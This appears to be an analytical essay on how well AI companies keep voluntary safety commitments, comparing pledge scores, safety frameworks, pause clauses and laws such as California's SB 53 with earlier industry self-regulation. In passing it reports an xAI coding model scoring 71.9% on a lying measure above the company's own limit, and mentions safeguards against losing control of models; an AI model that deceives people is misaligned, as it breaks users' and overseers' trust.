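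AI companies have part of this incentive, since an accident at one laboratory brought scrutiny on all of them in the summer of 2026. But they compete directly for customers and staff. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI plan to run a Standards Authority without government oversight. A regulator backed INPO, but the Authority would have to rely on whatever sanctions its members agreed to impose on themselves.

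### Sixteen companies and the White House pledges

The White House pledges of 2023 are the closest AI equivalent to the Climate Challenge, because companies joined in separate rounds. Wang and colleagues broke the eight pledges down into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems. Two of the researchers independently answered every question for each of the 16 signatories, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

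The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on the pledge to secure model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged 17% on it, and 11 companies scored zero. The five that scored above zero had all signed in the first round.

All the signatories made essentially the same promises, so their scores measure how well they kept those promises, not how demanding the promises were. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The July group's head start of less than two months can't explain much of the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before they were scored. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the July companies' business practices fitted the pledges better.

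| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023, in the Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 74.4% |
| Signed in July 2023, outside the forum | Inflection | 36.7% |
| Signed in September 2023, outside the forum | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024, outside the forum | Apple | 13.3% |

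Membership of the Frontier Model Forum explains the gap in scores at least as well as timing does. Inflection was the only July signatory outside the forum, and it scored below the September average. This is weak evidence, because Inflection is only one company and Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024. Still, the scores show no advantage from signing early once forum members are excluded. The forum also published technical reports intended partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments, so membership may have raised scores.

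The questions also suited some companies better than others. Several September signatories mostly build products on other companies' models, so they had few weights to protect and less to report. This sometimes raised their scores, because a company that made no audio or image models automatically got full marks on labelling.

Both rounds involved some pressure, because the White House had asked for them. The July group included the four companies whose chief executives the vice president had called in: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. These four received the highest scores. If government attention made companies promise things they didn't intend to do, one would expect these four to have lower scores than the others. The most likely explanation is that the government had called in the richest and most advanced developers, which could most easily fulfil the pledges.

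Some of the follow-through also came after new pressure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on sharing information with the government, because of their testing agreements. They signed these 13 months after the pledge and one day after the Assembly vote on SB 1047. Someone reading the scores would credit the pledge for the agreements, but the bill may have influenced them as much. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they would have done without it.

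### Frameworks written early and frameworks written to a deadline

Safety frameworks allow a better test of rigour, because each company wrote its own. At the Seoul summit, governments gave companies until February 2025 to publish one. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of these frameworks on how well they identify risks, analyse them, treat them with safeguards, and govern the process. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the same twelve, apparently in order of publication. The comparison below averages the scores by publication date.

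| First published | Companies | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 29.0% | 26.7% | 23.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
| Between the summit and January 2025 | Magic, Naver | 10.5% | 9.5% | 10.5% | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| 3 to 10 February 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI | 17.5% | 14.5% | 16.7% | 18.7% | 20.3% |

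The twelfth framework, from the chip maker Nvidia, came last in the list and scored 16%.

The three early frameworks scored much higher than the six that companies published in the last eight days. If the nine scores were split at random into a group of three and a group of six, the group of three would average 29% or more in only 3 of the 84 possible splits, or about 4%. The gap is widest for safeguards and narrowest for analysis, where companies define how much risk is too much. Almost all the companies scored badly on analysis, including those that had been working on it longest.

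However, the early group's lead comes entirely from Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%). Google DeepMind scored 20%, below G42 (24%) and Meta (21%), which both published at the deadline. Magic and Naver published months before the deadline but scored lower than five of the six companies that waited. So haste doesn't explain the low scores well. Magic and Naver are smaller developers, and their scores suggest that a company's resources matter more.

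Some companies also had more time than others to revise their frameworks before scoring. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company had by then been revising for more than a year and a half. Google DeepMind was on its third version by September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Most of the deadline frameworks had had less time to improve. SaferAI, where the scoring took place, also had a conflict of interest because it had helped G42 write its framework. Without G42, the deadline group averages 16.2%.

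Companies that published no framework cause a larger distortion, because they have no document to score. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight such companies among the 20 that eventually signed the Seoul commitments. The eight include IBM and Samsung, whose related documents METR does not count as frameworks for severe risks. Three signatories already had frameworks when the summit opened. If each missing framework counts as zero, the other 17 signatories score about 8% on average. By that measure the deadline produced weak commitments, but without it most of those companies might have published none.

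At a minimum, a framework should contain the danger thresholds that the Seoul signatories had promised. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of the twelve frameworks, including five of the six that appeared in the final week. The exception among those six was Cohere, which had the lowest score of all, 8%. Cohere also declined to cover the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves, arguing that research on it was still immature.

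Some of the strictest individual promises came from companies that published at the last moment. Amazon scored highest for protecting its models from theft (74%), and its nearly three pages on the subject name specific encryption standards. It runs the largest cloud computing business, so it could describe security it already had. G42 promised annual external audits and was the only company with a full management committee for AI risk. A company outside the five leading developers scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria.

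Stelling and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for that last result. The leading developers may have something to learn from the others, or companies outside the top five may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. If the second explanation is right, a company can score high for rigour and still follow through poorly.

The most useful comparison may be within the early group. OpenAI's framework counts as reactive, while Anthropic's policy is linked to outside events only by its date. The two scored within one point of each other. Google DeepMind's framework, whose link to a summit is also "timing only", scored well below both. Three documents are too few to show that pressure makes no difference, but nothing in this comparison suggests that it weakened OpenAI's framework.

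### The AI Safety Index

A separate set of grades covers what companies do as well as what they write. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, used 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, governance and preparation for existential risks. The institute collected evidence until 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine completed. Seven outside reviewers then graded the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades on the US scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

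The table compares the results with those from December 2025, which come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework grade, July 2026 | First framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) | B- | Before Seoul |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) | C+ | Before Seoul |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) | C | Before Seoul |
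| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | C- | February 2025 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) | D- | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) | D- | None |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | D | February 2025 (draft) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) | F | None |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | F | None |

The companies' ranking on safety frameworks follows the order of publication, with the three early companies first, then the two that published for the Seoul deadline, then the four with no framework. But xAI, which has a framework, scored only one step higher than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have none. One reviewer wrote that xAI's document had no defined decision-making authority or oversight body, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

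Pressure on a company's products did not visibly improve its framework either. Between the two editions, British, Californian and European authorities all opened investigations into Grok's sexualised images. xAI's framework grade fell from D+ to D, and the company skipped the institute's survey for the first time. Meta's grade rose from D+ to C- over the same months, as American and European legal deadlines for fuller frameworks approached. Each kind of pressure may have affected only its own target, which for the investigations was images rather than frameworks.

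The graders have their own views on AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks, and that prominent reviewers share its concerns. They include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who warned a United Nations conference about AI that same week. The institute's views also shape the indicators. One is whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another is whether the company completed the institute's own survey.

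Strict graders would lower every company's score, which matters little when comparing companies. Graders may also favour companies whose leaders talk about the risks the graders fear, which is a bigger concern. The scoring by Stelling and colleagues is a partial check on this because it is based only on what is in the documents, and it also ranks Anthropic and OpenAI first. However, it places Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, and the two assessments are not fully independent because the index's framework criteria came from SaferAI.

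Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts like its own. The company publishes its models' weights, which it says lets customers add whatever safety controls they need. It also considers letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone to be itself a risk. The objection is partly valid for indicators that test a model as released, such as those on resisting harmful requests. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework, despite promising one at Seoul. Nvidia and Cohere also release model weights, and both have published safety frameworks.

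### The most watched companies

All of these audits are hard to interpret because journalists, officials and protesters concentrate on the leading developers, which also have the most money, the largest safety teams and the most reason to document their work. High scores will therefore go with pressure even if pressure has no effect. Responsible Care had the opposite bias, because dirtier firms were more likely to join, which made the programme look worse. There are too few AI companies to correct for this statistically. The White House audit covers 16 companies, but its top six are all large developers that belong to the same industry body.

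Scoring published documents also biases results toward companies that write well about safety. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method would score a company too low if it had good practices but sparse documents, and too high if it ignored its own detailed promises. They gave xAI 75% for committing to tell the public about its risk assessments, and no company scored higher, even though xAI had released Grok 4 without the safety report it had promised.

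No published scores cover the commitments made after the break-ins of summer 2026. The index's evidence cutoff was about six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. But some of the new commitments address gaps that Stelling and colleagues had found in every framework. None of the twelve companies had promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and all scored zero. Anthropic has since given up any veto over METR's reports, apart from narrow redactions. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%, and OpenAI has since added its alert target and safety cases.

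All of these commitments are reactive, and in these respects they are more rigorous than the frameworks companies wrote under less pressure. The same break-in led to the White House accord of September 2026, which contains no dates or numbers. OpenAI knew which of its controls had failed and was writing rules for itself, while the accord had to suit six companies.

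## Do the commitments last?

Commitments can end or weaken in several ways. The clearest is formal withdrawal, as when Google deleted its weapons pledge. A company can also keep a promise but soften its wording, for example by changing "would" to "may". It can miss its own deadline, as xAI did in May 2025, or leave a promise on its website and ignore it. A law can also replace the promise. Neglect is the hardest of these to assign a date to, because nobody announces it.

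Lifespans are hard to compare because many commitments are still in force, some only months old. Averaging only those that have ended makes commitments look shorter-lived than they are, because a commitment made in 2024 is included only if it ended quickly.

Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Each time a patient dies, they calculate the share who survived past that point, counting only patients followed for at least that long. Suppose companies made five pledges. They dropped one after one year and another after three, and the other three are still in force after two, four and four years. Four of the five (80%) outlasted the first year. Three were followed to the three-year mark, and two of those outlasted it. Multiplying 80% by two thirds gives an estimate that 53% of pledges last more than three years, whereas averaging only the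 two dropped pledges would give a lifespan of two years. With very few pledges, it is simpler to pick an age that all of them could have reached by now and count how many did.

### Online advertising after the threat passed

Around 2000, American advertising companies made a commitment under a threat of legislation, but the threat soon faded. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was worried about companies that tracked people across websites to target adverts, and in 1999 it invited them to discuss regulating themselves. The companies announced the Network Advertising Initiative at an FTC workshop that November. Its rules, finished in July 2000, let people opt out of tracking and barred members from using sensitive personal data to target adverts.

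The FTC praised the rules but still asked Congress for a law, because only a law could bind companies that refused to join or later left (Dixon, *The Network Advertising Initiative*, 2007). Congress never passed one (*AdChoices Compliance with Online Behavioral Advertising Notice and Choice Requirements*, 2021). On 4 October 2001 the agency's new chairman, Muris, stopped asking for one, arguing that it was "too soon to conclude" that a workable law was possible (*Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, 2001). eWeek reported the speech that day as a refusal (*FTCs Muris Says No to Privacy Legislation*, 2001).

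Dixon, who runs an advocacy group called the World Privacy Forum, reconstructed the Initiative's membership up to 2007 from archived web pages. The last two figures in the table come from comments that the Network Advertising Initiative (2010) sent to the FTC.

| Date | Full members | What the FTC was doing |
|---|---|---|
| November 1999 | 10 | Holding a workshop on online tracking |
| November 2000 | 12 | Had asked Congress for a law in July |
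| November 2001 | 5 | Had stopped asking in October |
| November 2002 and 2003 | 2 | Not seeking a law |
| November 2004 | 4 | Not seeking a law |
| November 2006 | 8 | Not seeking a law |
| August 2007 | 10 | About to hold a new workshop |
| About August 2008 | 15 | Had proposed guidelines of its own |
| February 2010 | 40 | Holding public meetings on privacy |

Companies seem to have kept the commitment only while a law looked likely, though the dates don't fully support this. Membership fell from 12 to five in the year to November 2001, and Muris spoke near the end of that period, so some companies had probably left before his speech. The dot-com crash was also putting internet companies out of business, and ClickZ's *Behavioral Targeting Firms to Reassess Self-Regulation Rules* reports that the Initiative's director linked the low point in membership to it. Mergers also account for part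 of the fall.

The crash doesn't explain everything. From 2002 the Initiative offered an associate membership that didn't require companies to follow its rules. 24/7 Media and L90, both full members in 2001, were associates a year later. They had survived the crash and still wanted to be listed, but no longer accepted the obligations.

The recovery came in two stages. Membership had grown to eight by 2006 without much attention from the FTC, so a healthier market probably explains that growth. The jump from 15 to 40 came during a recession, after the FTC had returned to the subject. The Initiative also raised its standards, rewriting its rules in 2008 and starting annual reviews of its members in 2009. The first review found ten companies that had not disclosed how long they kept people's data, and six had corrected this by the end of the year.

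World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures* describes other privacy bodies that faded in the same period. One of them, whose members sold information for locating people, closed in September 2001 and gave a federal law as the reason. But that law was almost two years old and covered financial institutions, not the group's members. When a company says a law has replaced its promise, it is therefore worth checking what the law covers.

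Even a law that does apply can protect people less than the promise it replaces. In March 2025 the Network Advertising Initiative stopped requiring members to follow its privacy code, because many states had passed privacy laws of their own. MediaPost's *NAI Scraps Privacy Code, Offers Framework Instead* points out that some of those laws don't appear to give people the right to refuse targeted adverts, which the code had guaranteed. The Initiative itself continues, with 74 members in its 2025 report, so an organisation can continue after dropping the commitment it was set up to keep. The AI companies' White House pledges could end similarly, because the companies meant them to last only until regulation covered "substantially the same issues".

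### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Three revisions show how AI companies have retreated from important promises.

| Company and date | Earlier promise | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 4 February 2025 | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms | Case-by-case judgement of benefits and risks, consistent with international law and human rights |
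| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | No release of a model above "medium" risk | "High" risk models allowed with safeguards; OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases such a model without comparable ones |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A pause if safeguards fell behind a model's abilities | No general promise to pause |

Google withdrew its pledge 15 days after President Trump's inauguration, which its chief executive had attended, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted. Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the new principles, doesn't mention weapons or surveillance. The reasons it gives are the global competition for leadership in AI, the company's belief that democracies should lead, and the common standards that governments and other bodies had published since 2018. In the same post, Google strengthened another commitment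 by announcing a fuller version of its safety framework.

Google left room for revision in its 2018 principles, promising "concrete standards" but also "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". Human Rights Watch researcher Anna Bacciarelli said the decision showed why voluntary principles can't replace regulation, according to the BBC's *Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons*. Amnesty International called on Google to reverse the change and on governments to pass binding rules.

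Staff pressure had helped to produce the pledge, but staff had since lost much of their influence. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites a former employee who resigned over Project Maven and said that Google responded to that protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Layoffs across the industry had weakened employees further. In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. About 1,000 employees eventually signed a protest letter, compared with more than 4,000 in 2018, and Google kept the deal.

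Google's agreement with the Pentagon states that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Congress was far from passing limits on military AI, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

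Google still has limits on military work after dropping the pledge. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. But since 2025 Google has had no published rule that outsiders could use to predict those limits.

OpenAI's revision divided safety experts. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so allowing "high" risk models with safeguards was a smaller change than it sounds. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that OpenAI also stopped testing models before release for the ability to manipulate people, and planned to handle that danger through its terms of service and by monitoring use. One outside researcher found this reasonable because such abilities are hard to test in advance.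 Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments, but was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

The clause about rivals drew sharper criticism. The case for it is that one company's safeguards achieve little if people can get the same dangerous abilities elsewhere. OpenAI also said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, replied that competitive pressure governed its decisions. The clause also ties OpenAI's standards to those of its least careful rival. If every developer had such a clause, a single reckless release could lead the whole industry to loosen its safeguards.

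OpenAI faced little legal pressure to keep the stricter version. No American law yet required a safety framework, and California's governor had vetoed SB 1047 the previous September. Europe's code of practice was still a draft, and its latest version had made testing for disinformation voluntary.

Anthropic gave the most detailed reasons for its revision. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, includes his account.

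Karnofsky has identified a real problem, but it affects any threshold that would hurt a company to cross, and Anthropic could have kept the pause and let outsiders with no stake in the result do the measuring. Gallagher also quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". She concludes that Anthropic's policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic. In February 2026, no scandal or investigation was pressing the company to keep the pause clause, and competition gave it a strong reason to drop it.

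### Weaker promises, then real pauses

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near a danger threshold. Axios reported that the reviewers said this "moving the goalposts" had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Zhu's count of changes between versions of these frameworks also suggests that the commitments have weakened.

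Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their training after an incident, even though both had loosened their earlier promises to stop.

The 2026 pauses don't show that the reviewers were wrong, because those pauses were much more limited than the ones the old promises described. Under Anthropic's original clause, a pause had no time limit and would have lasted until the safeguards were ready. The 2026 pauses lasted between 11 days and several weeks and left the companies' existing products on sale. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, said that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

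Karnofsky's account suggests why an incident can make a company pause when a threshold doesn't. The company usually decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it has a commercial reason to decide that the model hasn't. OpenAI couldn't deny the break-in at Hugging Face, because Hugging Face had already published its own report. Engineers can also learn from an accident what to repair, so managers can expect the pause to be short. In this case, Anthropic and Meta also had their own accidents to deal with, which made pausing less of a competitive risk for OpenAI.

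Advance promises remain useful for dangers that give no early warning. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the first visible incident might be the catastrophe. Written thresholds also still had some effect, since OpenAI kept its "Critical" level in the 2025 revision and restricted Astra because of it.

### What predicts how long a promise lasts

The record includes seven standing promises by individual companies, made before December 2024, not to build, sell or release something. Enough time has passed for all seven to have lasted two and a half years.

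| Promise | Link grade | What happened to it | Age when weakened, or in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI for weapons, 2018 | Attributed | Withdrawn | 6 years 8 months |
| IBM: no general-purpose facial recognition, 2020 | Named | In force, by IBM's account | 6 years 6 months |
| Amazon: no police use of Rekognition, 2020 | Attributed | Extended with no end date | 6 years 6 months |
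| Microsoft: no facial recognition for US police, 2020 | Attributed | Extended to a newer product | 6 years 6 months |
| Anthropic: pause clause, 2023 | Timing only | Withdrawn | 2 years 5 months |
| OpenAI: limit on releasing risky models, 2023 | Attributed | Softened | 1 year 4 months |
| Google DeepMind: pause clause, 2024 | Timing only | Weakened by mid-2026 | About 2 years at most |

Four of the five reactive promises were still intact after two and a half years, while neither of the two non-reactive ones was. This is weak evidence that pressure makes promises last, because three of the four that lasted are facial-recognition moratoria from the same week and count as little more than one observation.

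It is fairer to compare promises of the same kind. Meta's and OpenAI's frameworks are reactive, while Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's are linked to outside events only by timing. All four companies have since weakened their promises to pause, so whether a commitment was reactive does not by itself predict how long it will last.

A better predictor of whether a commitment lasts is how much the company would lose by keeping it when it falls due. IBM gave up almost no revenue and has had little reason to reverse its commitment. Pause clauses required no sacrifice until models came close to the thresholds. Google's weapons pledge meant giving up more business as military demand for AI grew, and by 2026 a company that refused the Pentagon could face severe retaliation.

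Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is an exception. In early 2026 the company refused to give the military permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes, because it objected to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and told defence contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic kept its position despite this, even though it dropped the pause clause in the same period. It lost some customers by refusing, whereas a long pause could have ended its place among the leading developers.

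All three companies that revised their promises cited rivals' conduct in some form, a factor closely related to cost. The facial-recognition moratoria also fit this explanation. Amazon, IBM and Microsoft acted almost together, so none of them lost police customers to the other two, though smaller specialist firms kept selling to the police. The Pentagon dispute fits poorly, because OpenAI, xAI and Google all accepted terms that Anthropic had refused.

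Outside checking has exposed broken promises more often than it has prevented them. Gallagher describes three cases:

- About a week after xAI set its 50% limit on lying in August 2025, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.
- In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cyberattacks, without all the safeguards its framework appeared to require. The company said that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act alone for long periods. It admitted that it had no robust way to measure that ability.
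- The same month, Google shipped an update to its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Its framework requires new risk evaluations after a material improvement, but at first Google pointed to the ones it had done on the older model. It later said it had run additional tests before the launch.

In each case outsiders noticed the problem only after the release, and they had no power to reverse it. xAI has since removed its numerical limit, which suggests that companies can find it embarrassing to keep a promise that is precise enough to check. Checking was weaker in the advertising industry, because the firm that handled complaints about the Initiative published less and less about them and stopped reporting them separately in 2006. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can see much more than these outsiders could, but they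 have been there for only weeks or months.

### Laws that enforce what companies wrote

California's SB 53 gives some promises legal force by fining large developers that don't follow their own published frameworks. The law lists subjects that a framework must cover, such as danger thresholds and security, but lets each company decide how strict to be.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is based on the same idea. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet been tested.

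Under SB 53, a developer can still rewrite its framework as long as it publishes its reasons, or keep its more demanding promises in a separate document that the law doesn't cover and change them freely. Gallagher reports that Anthropic did the latter shortly before SB 53 took effect, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. She describes that document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from removing the pause clause from its voluntary policy seven or eight weeks after the law took effect.

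A law that enforces only companies' voluntary promises therefore gives them a reason to promise less. Advertising companies had a similar incentive in 2001. In the same speech where he declined to back a new law, Muris announced that the FTC would spend 50% more on privacy and check whether companies kept their published promises. A company that left the Initiative had fewer promises for the agency to enforce.

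The policy analyst Dean Ball defends SB 53's approach, arguing that AI is changing too fast for legislators to write good standards into law. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules, but objects to letting the regulated companies write them. She points to financial auditing, where an expert body independent of the audited companies writes the accounting standards under a federal regulator's oversight.

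Another weakness is that the fine for one violation is capped at $1 million. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026, a rate that brings in $1 million in less than half an hour. Repeated violations would cost more, and a public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine.

The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers, which OpenAI disputes, directly tests SB 53 because it concerns a promise in a framework that OpenAI wrote partly for that law. In November, California sued OpenAI on the broader charge that the company misled and endangered the public. If the lawsuit succeeds, companies will gain less by moving their promises into documents that SB 53 doesn't cover.

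SB 53 may itself be short-lived. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would both replace it with federal duties. In March 2026, the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks. If Congress followed that recommendation, American developers could again abandon their frameworks without breaking any US AI law.
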